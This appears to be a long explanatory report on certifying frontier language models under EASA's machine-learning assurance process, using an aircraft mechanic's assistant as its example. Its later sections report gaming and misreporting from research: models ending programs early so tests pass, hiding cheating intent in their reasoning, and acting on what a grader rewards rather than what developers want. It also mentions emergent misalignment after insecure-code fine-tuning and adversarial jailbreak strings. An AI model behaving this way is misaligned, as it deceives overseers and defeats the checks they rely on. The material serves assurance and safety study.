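| Gap (ε) | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,520 |
| 2 points | 9,500 |
| 1 point | 38,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.8 million |

The formula does not include the number of parameters, the training data or the kind of training, so it works equally well for a model with a million parameters or a trillion. A supplier that can reach the model only over the internet can also use it. I think this resolves the concern about scale, at least for LM-04. The 2,000 questions that looked feasible earlier would give a gap of 4.4 points. Reducing it to one point would take about 18 person-years at the same 45 minutes per question.

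Wait, one adjustment matters for safety work.

The formula allows for any error rate, but it requires more trials than necessary when failures are very rare. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100,000, the supplier needs (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 trials.

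For large aircraft, the limit for failures with major effects, the kind that DAL C covers, is roughly one in 100,000 flight hours. The comparison is loose because a question to an assistant isn't a flight hour, but it shows why testing alone soon becomes impractical. To demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in a billion, the usual figure for catastrophic failures, the supplier would need about 3 billion trials.

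Repeating questions doesn't help much. Asking each of 2,000 questions 150 times produces 300,000 answers, but they mostly show how consistent the model is on those 2,000 questions.

The fallback also makes LM-14 circular, because the test set that produces the bound can't independently confirm it. A second sample would fix this. The supplier could derive its bound from the written questions and then compare it with the error rate in a supervised trial.

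### When service differs from the test

All these bounds assume that the test questions are a random sample of those the system will receive in service, and the guarantee can fail if they aren't. Suppose the assistant's error rate is guaranteed to be at most 2%, but 10% of real requests are of a kind missing from the test. The guarantee covers only the other 90%, so the true error rate could be as high as 0.9 × 2% + 10%, or 11.8%. Testing on more questions of the old kind won't reduce the 10 percentage points that come from the missing kind.

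MLEAP found that an Airbus model for transcribing air traffic control radio did very well on Airbus's own recordings, which came from a few French airports, but poorly on open recordings from elsewhere in Europe. EASA's slides list overfitting to the data source and audio quality among the possible causes. A generalisation bound calculated from the French recordings could have been valid for similar recordings and still have misled anyone using the model at other European airports.

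The mix of questions an assistant receives can also shift after approval, and a model that recognises when it is being tested may behave differently in use, even on identical questions.

Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing bounds with other methods, including conformal prediction, which uses past cases to decide how many answers to list. A troubleshooting aid might list enough fault codes to include the right one at least 95% of the time, giving one code for an easy fault and six for a confusing one. That would suit a mechanic, but the 95% is an average across faults and depends on new faults resembling past ones.

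### What formal methods can prove

Generalisation bounds concern average performance, while LM-12 and LM-13 concern what happens when the input changes. LM-12 covers stability under ordinary disturbances, meaning that a small change in the input must cause only a small change in the output. Formally, if ‖x′ − x‖ < α, then ‖f̂(x′) − f̂(x)‖ < β. LM-13 covers adverse conditions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to make the model fail.

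Formal methods can cover every disturbed version of an image within a given range, whereas testing covers only a sample. One approach, abstract interpretation, replaces each pixel with an interval of possible values and computes an interval for each neuron's output. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. At the end, each possible answer has an interval of scores. If the lowest score for "crater" is above the highest score for "no crater", no disturbance in the range can change the answer.

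Interval arithmetic loses information about how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives the range −1 to 1 because it treats the two terms as independent. These overestimates accumulate over many layers. More elaborate shapes, such as zonotopes and polytopes, preserve some of the dependencies but require more computation.

MLEAP tried this on a small network that detects craters in images. When every pixel could vary by one brightness level, the polytope method proved the answer stable for 1,212 of 1,312 images. At two levels, it proved only 157 stable. The slides don't establish whether the network is that fragile or the method is too crude, since failing to find a proof doesn't mean a harmful disturbance exists.

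Even the 1,212 proofs are local, since each covers only a tiny region around one image and not the images in between. Galibert and colleagues say that most properties engineers can currently verify are also local, except in some cases where the model has few inputs. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 collaboration with Collins Aerospace, demonstrated formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, and concluded that the tools still need to scale better.

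A frontier model is far larger than any of these networks, but the more basic difficulty is that a proof needs a definition of a small change, and text doesn't have an obvious one. Changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a text, while a complete rewrite may preserve it.

Listing the permitted changes gets around this. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues used intervals to train small text classifiers that were provably robust to swapping words for listed alternatives. A filter that accepts or rejects mechanics' questions might be small enough for this method. For the assistant itself, a question with 15 replaceable words and four choices for each has about a billion versions, and someone would still have to specify which answers count as the same.

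### Rewording as the language model's sensor noise

Rewording is probably the best substitute for sensor noise, because mechanics will describe the same fault in different ways and the answer shouldn't depend on the wording.

Small changes to a prompt could sharply reduce the accuracy of older language models. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, and found differences of up to 76 points in one model's accuracy. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant clause to school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. These are worst cases from models far behind today's, so they aren't estimates for current ones.

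The problem hasn't gone away, as the reworded MMLU questions showed, although memorisation explains part of that drop in accuracy.

The supplier can measure this for its own product. It could write five rewordings of each of its 2,000 questions, have a mechanic confirm that the meaning is unchanged, and count a question as passed only if the assistant answers all six versions correctly. At two minutes per rewording, the checking would take about 330 hours. An assistant that gets 95% of individual answers right will pass about 74% of the questions if its errors are unrelated, and 95% if it fails all six versions of every question it gets wrong. The supplier should also ask each original question six times, because some of the variation may be random rather than caused by the wording.

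Each question with its rewordings counts as one trial, so the test-set bound still applies, with the same gap of 4.4 points. The result covers the kinds of rewording the supplier thought of. It is weaker than a proof, but it covers a more realistic range of changes than two levels of brightness.

Adversarial inputs are harder because an attacker won't choose wordings at random. EASA suggests using optimisation algorithms to search for inputs that make a model fail, then adding them to the training data. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used this kind of search on language models to find strings of text that made chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse. Strings found on open models often worked on commercial ones. The supplier of the mechanic's assistant could run such a search, but it can't retrain the underlying model on the results. It would have to block the attacks with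 a filter or ask the developer for a fix, and a new version of the model would need a new test.

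## Repeatable training when each stage builds on the last

A test set measures one finished model, but EASA also wants evidence about the process that produced it. The model may have passed its tests because of a lucky training run. Also, if a team later corrects its data and retrains, it needs the new model to be about as good as the approved one.

### Three objectives for the training process

Under LM-07, the applicant is asked to show that the training process is reproducible. Under LM-11, the applicant is asked to analyse how stable the learning algorithm is when something changes. EASA's examples of changes include replaced data points, labelling errors, different random starting values and different hyperparameters (settings the team chooses, such as the size of each training step). Under CM-01, which covers configuration management, the team has to identify, version and archive the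 data sets behind the frozen model and the tools that transformed the data, and control every change to them.

"Reproducible" can mean that the same data, code and seed give exactly the same parameters. (The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values and the order of the data.) It can also mean that a new seed gives a different model that performs about as well. EASA doesn't say which meaning it intends in LM-07, but it proposes methods such as resampling the data, which suggests the second. The record-keeping in CM-01 mostly helps with the first.

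LM-07 applies only to supervised learning, so a developer whose pretraining counted as unsupervised would not have to meet it. This would help the developer little, because LM-11 and CM-01 apply to both kinds of learning.

### Thirty runway detectors

A team can retrain a small network many times. If one training run takes five hours on one graphics processor, 30 runs with different seeds take 150 hours, less than a week. The team can then repeat the runs with some images replaced, some labels deliberately wrong, or slightly different hyperparameters.

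Suppose the true position of a runway corner is pixel 200, and five of the trained networks put it at 203, 199, 205, 201 and 202. Their average is 202, so the bias is 2 pixels. The variance, the average squared distance from 202, is 4. The average squared error from the true position is 8, which follows the general rule for a known true value:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Under LM-07, the applicant should choose a kind of model complex enough to keep bias low but not so complex that variance becomes high. This textbook advice fits large networks poorly. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that test error can start falling again once a model has more than enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly.

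Thirty runs are enough to estimate the usual spread, but not to find rare bad runs. If one run in 20 goes wrong, a team that does ten runs has a 60% chance of seeing no bad run. It would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Why frontier developers train once

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months. Thirty such runs in a row would take at least seven and a half years, and the model would be obsolete long before they finished.

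Cost also limits repeat runs in much smaller projects. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for its main experiments because of computing costs.

Exact replay is also hard because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Thousands of processors working in parallel may add their results in a different order each time, and the tiny differences grow over a long run. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training somewhat.

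People also intervene during training. Google's 2022 report on its PaLM language model describes about 20 sudden jumps in the loss while the largest version was being trained. After each jump, the engineers restarted training from an earlier saved copy and skipped a few hundred batches of data. The jumps didn't recur when they later trained on the same batches from a different saved copy. A developer can log each intervention, but a run with a new seed would have jumps at different points and need different interventions.

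CM-01 itself is much more achievable. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, which fits on three large hard drives. The developer would also have to keep the code, settings, intervention log and intermediate models. In the reinforcement learning stages, it would also need to save the model's own outputs, since they are part of the training data. It can archive people's judgements of those outputs, though it can't make people repeat them.

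### What changes with the seed

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of repeated training runs that covers several model sizes. It adds nine new runs to the existing one for each of five sizes of the open Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All 50 runs used the same corpus of 300 billion tokens and the same settings, and differed only in their starting values and in how documents were grouped into batches.

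Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent between seeds, which is encouraging for developers trying to meet LM-07. The two outliers were both among the ten runs of the largest model. Both had jumps in their loss, so a developer would probably have noticed something wrong.

Agreement on individual answers was much weaker. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5. On a question with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer only about 62% of the time. Better models would agree more because they're usually right, so two models with 95% accuracy must agree on at least 90% of questions. But they could still fail on completely different questions, and an incident record for one would then be a poor guide to the other.

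Some abilities vary even more. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found tasks on which models of the same size split into two groups, succeeding or failing depending on the seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in Pythia training runs. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did.

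Frontier models are probably large enough to avoid this problem for simple skills like repetition. But the abilities that models can only just learn at that size may depend on luck in the same way. Nobody outside the companies has the repeated training runs needed to check.

Adding a training stage can introduce instability. Some researchers first train a model briefly on artificial languages, hoping that it will then learn human language with less text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports three runs of each set-up, and the extra stage sometimes helped in one run and hurt in another run of the same set-up. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* reports a more consistent benefit to average performance, of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points across three seeds. On a grammar benchmark, though, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have given the wrong sign.

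### Predicting a large run from small ones

Frontier developers have a partial substitute for repetition. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and predict the loss of the large model before training it. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula for a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the loss that scaling cannot remove. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens should reach a loss of about 2.58, and the 70-billion-parameter model above should reach 1.86. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data they recovered from the original paper's charts. Their version gives 2.53 and 1.93, so the two fits differ a little more at the larger scale, which is the one that matters.

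Within a company, the method can work well. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 says the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

An applicant could build a reasonable means of compliance on this. It would train several sizes of small model with ten seeds each, predict the large model's loss and how much that loss normally varies between seeds, and commit to a tolerance before the main run starts. All 50 PolyPythias runs used about 0.2% of the computation that the 70-billion-parameter model would need, so the extra computation isn't an obstacle. If the large run's loss fell outside the tolerance, the applicant would have to explain why.

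The prediction depends on the small and large runs using the same recipe and responding to it in the same way. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses training methods that have little effect or even do harm in small runs but help a lot in large ones. A developer that relied on very small models could badly misjudge such a method.

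### What OpenAI's loss record adds

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which calls for developers to use this measure for shared safety standards. The losses are averages on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.91 is like choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 is like choosing between 2.1.

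METR, which evaluates frontier models, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Someone who had extended the old line by nine months would have expected a drop of under 0.02, but the new line gives about 0.12.

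METR's horizontal axis shows dates rather than computation, so this isn't a failed scaling law. gw thinks OpenAI may have solved some long-standing pretraining problems, applied two years of saved-up research and then scaled up quickly. If so, the training recipe changed, and OpenAI's own small runs might have predicted the result well. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. An authority would want that too, along with the predictions OpenAI made before each run.

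The measurements may also have flaws. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits the held-out data set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden bend could be an artefact.

### Equal loss, unequal models

Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would leave out most of what later stages do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal index of general capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report these figures:

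| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o and o3 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o and o1 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

Ranking these models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, although o3 beats it by 12 points. Lorica attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

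Developers can forecast some capabilities. OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of coding problems, but reported that other abilities remained hard to predict. Behaviour is even harder to predict, because no scaling law gives the probability that an AI assistant for mechanics will admit it doesn't know something, and that probability depends heavily on the later training stages.

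### A chain of W's

EASA's rule on transfer learning shows what those stages might require. When a team retrains an existing model, objectives LM-01 to LM-15 and nearly all the data objectives apply to the new training. The team must also analyse what the starting model can do (RU-02) and prepare to deactivate unused functions (RU-03).

The rule is for supervised learning, so it reaches the reinforcement learning stages only by analogy. Applied to a frontier developer's own pipeline, it would produce one W per trained model:

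| Training | Starting point | What an independent test set would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Random values | Prediction of unseen text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Base model | Responses to unseen requests |
| Reward model for RLHF | Usually the fine-tuned model | Agreement with people on unseen pairs of responses |
| RLHF | Fine-tuned model | People's ratings of responses to unseen requests |
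| Reasoning training | Model after RLHF | Success on unseen tasks |

That makes five test sets. The developer should also check that each new stage hasn't damaged what the earlier ones achieved. This would mean repeating one earlier test on the fine-tuned model, two on the model after RLHF, and three on the final model. If every repeat needed a new test set because engineers had studied the previous results, the total would rise to 11.

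Even 11 sets of 2,000 questions would take at most 16,500 hours to write and check, or about ten years of work for one person. A frontier developer could easily afford that. Keeping the sets independent is harder, because EASA bans common data points only between a test set and the "corresponding" training and validation sets. Read literally, this rule would allow the reasoning stage's test set to include questions the base model had already seen in pretraining. A sensible authority would require each test set to be independent of the data from every earlier stage too.

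A developer could convincingly argue that one W around the final model is enough for performance, since the intermediate models never go into service and the bound from a test set holds however many stages came before. The argument is weaker for repeatability, because a developer that sees only the final result can't tell which stage made it vary.

Treating the stages separately also makes repeated training more practical, because later stages usually take far less computation than pretraining. A developer could repeat at least the fine-tuning many times from the same saved base model and meet LM-07 and LM-11 for that stage. The evidence would hold only for that base model, and the developer would have to restart the whole chain for a new one.

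Anyone comparing those repeats would need to look beyond the average score. In 2020, Thomas McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times from the same starting point to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. BERT is tiny by today's standards, and current models handle such sentences easily, but the same kind of variation can go unnoticed when a test set has few examples of a particular mistake.

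### When a later stage changes earlier behaviour

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the new training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never gave such answers.

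The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. That model didn't show the broad change, which suggests the apparent intent behind the examples mattered more than the code.

A test set made from the same kind of coding examples would have missed all of this. A more careful test might have missed it too. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only if the request contained a certain phrase, its other bad behaviour also appeared only with that phrase.

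Ordinary data can also have side effects. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning chatbots on common, harmless instruction data made them somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests. An April 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that fine-tuning four models on small data sets made them better at following instructions about the form of their written reasoning, raising their average score from 2.9% to 8.8% on tasks unlike those in the training data. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also became deceptive elsewhere, which makes the design of rewards itself a safety question.

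There is no clear limit to how many of a frontier model's behaviours a new training stage might disturb. The supplier of the mechanic's assistant only has to check behaviour within the assistant's operating domain. If it fine-tunes the model on old fault reports, it should repeat the tests for that whole domain, even though the new data concerned only fault codes. Those tests should include whether the assistant still consults the manual and admits uncertainty.

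## Verifying training by human feedback and by reinforcement learning on reasoning

Reinforcement learning, which usually comes last in a frontier model's training, largely determines whether the mechanic's assistant looks things up in the manual and admits when it is unsure. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper has no objectives for reinforcement learning.

### When the model generates its own training data

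In Issue 2, EASA says that reinforcement learning suits cases where an agent has an environment to "practise" in. The agent's actions there affect the data it learns from. A runway detector's training images, by contrast, all exist before training starts, so reviewers can inspect them, count them by ODD cell and check their labels in advance.

A developer that applies reinforcement learning to a language model also starts with a fixed set of requests or problems to give the model. Reviewers could check these under EASA's ordinary data objectives. But the model generates the responses, which change as it changes. If the model never produces a certain kind of answer, training can't reward or discourage it. If the model begins to favour long answers, most of the later training data will be long answers. Nobody can check before training whether these data are complete or representative.

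A label on a runway image gives the right answer and doesn't depend on the network's output, but the reward that replaces it only scores answers the model has already given. The developer therefore relies on a scoring method designed before those answers existed.

EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 3, which adds reinforcement learning, gives no objectives for environments or rewards. Issue 2 hints at what such objectives might cover, since it says assurance should consider whether the "data or scenarios" used in development are correct, complete and representative. Mefby's summary of the new draft also puts scenarios alongside data in the first V. In its September 2026 paper, EASA still listed reinforcement learning among the emerging technologies for discussion at its AI conference.

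A scenario is easy to picture for an aircraft that learns to taxi in a simulator, but harder for RLHF, where an episode typically ends after the model writes one response and receives one score.

### From a rater's choice to a new model

RLHF starts with people comparing answers. For example, the model gives two answers to a question about low hydraulic pressure, and a rater picks the one they think is better. The developer collects many thousands of these choices. An authority would want to know who the raters are, what instructions they had, how long they spent and whether they could check the facts. A rater who has never worked on an aircraft will tend to pick the answer that reads better.

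When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, in 2022, its raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and raters make mistakes independently, the probability q that a rater is right satisfies q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, so q is about 84%. The true figure could be lower, because raters who share a preference for confident answers will agree with each other even when they are wrong.

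Next, the developer trains the reward model to predict the choices. The usual formula turns the difference between two answers' scores, r(x, A) and r(x, B), into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.9, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 75%. Training makes the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score has no absolute meaning. If both answers give the wrong torque, the rater still picks one, and the scores don't show that neither was fit to use.

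A developer can test a reward model much like any other classifier, on comparisons kept out of training. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of raters who had supplied its training data about 72% of the time, and those of new raters about 70%. The W-shaped process suits this step fairly well because the step has labelled data and an independent test.

The last step trains the assistant itself to maximise the quantity introduced earlier:

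E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The KL term is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the new model's answers, so it grows as the new model drifts from the starting model π₀. If training could solve this exactly, the result would be

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Each extra point of reward therefore multiplies an answer's odds by e^(1/β). Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer 99% of the time and a fluent but wrong one 1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores the wrong one 2 points higher. The wrong answer's share rises to about 36% with β = 0.5 and to more than 99% with β = 0.2.

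An authority would want to know β and how far the final model drifted. It would also have to test the final model's behaviour directly, because that model's answers differ from those on which the developer tested the reward model. While developing its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, Meta found that a reward model's accuracy could fall quickly as the chat model's answers changed, so it collected new comparisons every week.

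### Problems that a program can check

In reasoning-focused training, a program usually scores the model's attempts. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

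Fatigue and a preference for fluent style don't affect the checker's scores, but it measures only what somebody wrote it to measure. If one of the two passing programs solves the problem and the other just contains the expected outputs, both get +1.7. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned during training to end a program before all the tests had run, which the environment counted as a success.

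Checkers also reject good work. Many of the faulty tests OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct programs for lacking details nobody had asked for. Training tasks built in the same way probably have similar faults, and training on them would reward models for guessing hidden requirements.

The environment needs verification too, including which files and tools the model can reach and what happens after a crash or a timeout. Even an environment that works as intended can train the wrong habit. If a developer trained an assistant with a practice manual whose torque values never changed, the assistant could earn full reward by memorising them instead of looking them up.

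### Methods from safety engineering

Safety engineers have begun to work out how to assure reinforcement learning, though on systems far smaller than frontier models. The University of York's AMLAS is a method for building a safety argument for a learned component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

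AMLAS-RL replaces data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers can't see it. The usual data requirements apply to the simulator, which has to reproduce the real dynamics accurately, cover the operating environment and supply inputs like those from the real sensors.

The example is a simulated delivery vehicle with 48 range readings as input and two wheel speeds as output. It must reach its goal before running out of energy on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle on no more than 10% of missions. Its reward is its progress towards the goal, minus a small penalty for each step in an unsafe zone and a large penalty for a collision.

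| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random trials but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to revise the plans. The time in unsafe zones is the more convincing failure, because the success rates are too close to tell apart with this many trials. The passes are also weaker evidence than they look, because an average of 15.9 steps doesn't show that every mission took fewer than 20.

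An error in the paper's reward formula shows why someone should review the reward. As printed, the formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would give the vehicle 10 points for a collision. The trained vehicle mostly avoided the obstacle, so the error is presumably only in the text. A reviewer can spot a wrong sign in a three-line formula, but nobody can check a reward model with billions of parameters by reading it.

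*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposes requirements at four levels, from D up to A, depending on how critical and autonomous the application is. The requirements cover the choice of algorithm, the simulated environment, the agent, its actions, the hazards and later updates, but there is no separate set for the reward. Ribeiro and colleagues had not yet applied the proposal to a real case when they published it.

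At level C, the applicant analyses which actions the agent takes in the most common states, and what sequences of actions follow. A supplier could do something like this for the mechanic's assistant by working through the most common faults. At levels A and B, an agent based on a neural network may operate only in tested combinations of state and action. If the "state" is everything the mechanic has typed, the assistant could answer only questions it was asked in testing, and a simpler lookup table could do the same.

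Other aviation projects use rewards simple enough for engineers to discuss term by term. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent whose reward is a weighted sum of terms for following the route, keeping aircraft apart and not issuing commands too often. The researchers chose the weights by trying different settings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* lists similar reward terms for an agent trained in simulations that draw on more than 20 million flights.

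*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts an established hazard analysis method, judges its agent safe only near its training conditions. These include obstacles of a fixed size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. The agent didn't always keep the minimum distance from obstacles, so the researchers added a penalty to the reward.

All of this work relies on a simulator that engineers can compare with the real world and on outcomes they can measure, such as distance. A language model's developer has no comparable simulator of a mechanic who reads an answer and decides what to do, and no unit for measuring helpfulness. The hidden verification plan transfers much better to language models, because a developer can withhold some of its checkers and tasks from the team that trains the model.

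### High reward and unintended behaviour

In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when a language model optimises a reward model too hard. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they trained a language model against one of the small reward models, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL drift, the gold score roughly followed

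gold score = d(a − b · ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger reward models and more comparison data raised the gold score that training could reach. The drift penalty didn't improve the gold score for a given amount of drift, so its effect resembled stopping the training early. A developer can find the peak only if it has a better measure than the reward it is training on.

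People can be fooled in a similar way. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people limited time to judge answers from a model before and after RLHF. RLHF didn't make the model better at the tasks, but it increased the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24% for reading questions and 18% for programming problems.

Checking the answers more carefully reveals those failures, but that isn't always enough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates models that act on what they believe their grader rewards instead of what their users or developers want. Such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

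The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Any difference in the copies' behavior shows whose preferences the model follows. As a control, some documents described made-up EU laws, and one of them claimed that EASA requires a particular kind of program loop in certified software. In a check on short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whose preferences each of three models had learned to follow.

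They then tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
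| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the columns grew from 16 to 78 points. An authority that ran only an ordinary honesty test, in which the model expects a reward for honesty, would have seen results like those in the right-hand column and concluded that the later version was more honest.

Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and found that its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 points on average. The shift was 86 points for a version trained to cheat on tests. The tasks mostly involve programming, and the o3 versions aren't commercially available, so these figures aren't estimates for a released assistant. But they show that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of behaviour without anyone intending it.

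The problem is sometimes visible in written reasoning, where some models openly discuss what a grader will check. But Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the model never mentioned grading.

Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues (2025) also penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating. An auditor who relied on the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. The researchers advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

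### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

Reinforcement learning can also change behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts at a set of problems express no doubt, and 80% of these pass, compared with 60% of the rest. If training copies attempts in proportion to their pass rates, the share that express no doubt rises to 0.24/0.66, or 36%, after one round. If the pass rates stay the same, it reaches about 88% after ten rounds. The share that express doubt therefore falls from 70% to about 12%, even though tone isn't part of the check.

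Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation. If offspring inherit a trait unchanged, the change in its average equals the trait's covariance with fitness, divided by average fitness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the same idea to GRPO. In a small artificial example, a trait became more common when it was positively correlated with the quality that earned reward, and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that appeared in none of the attempts couldn't spread.

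Developers might be able to forecast such side effects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning helped predict its behaviour after reinforcement learning, although some behaviours became much more or less common. Combining how common a behaviour was at the start with its average advantage under the reward improved the predictions.

An applicant could use this method to predict how often the model will express uncertainty after training, set a tolerance in advance and explain any result outside it. But the method would work only for behaviours that somebody thought to measure.

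Reward-seeking may itself be a trait that spreads easily. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to make models rely on it more, because it scores well in many environments. Intuitively, guessing what the grader wants can help on nearly every task, whereas a trick for fixing one kind of bug helps on only a few.

If this is right, it could create a difficulty for the W-shaped process. EASA wants scenarios to cover the whole operating domain, which normally means adding variety. The added variety could improve the model's coverage while also encouraging the model to seek reward.

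### Whether a wrong reward is just a wrong label

An engineer who knows the W-shaped process might see little new here. Runway labels are sometimes wrong too, and EASA already asks applicants to check labels and study how labelling errors affect training. On this view, a reward model that prefers wrong answers can be treated like a bad annotator, and the developer should measure its error rate, correct the worst mistakes and train again.

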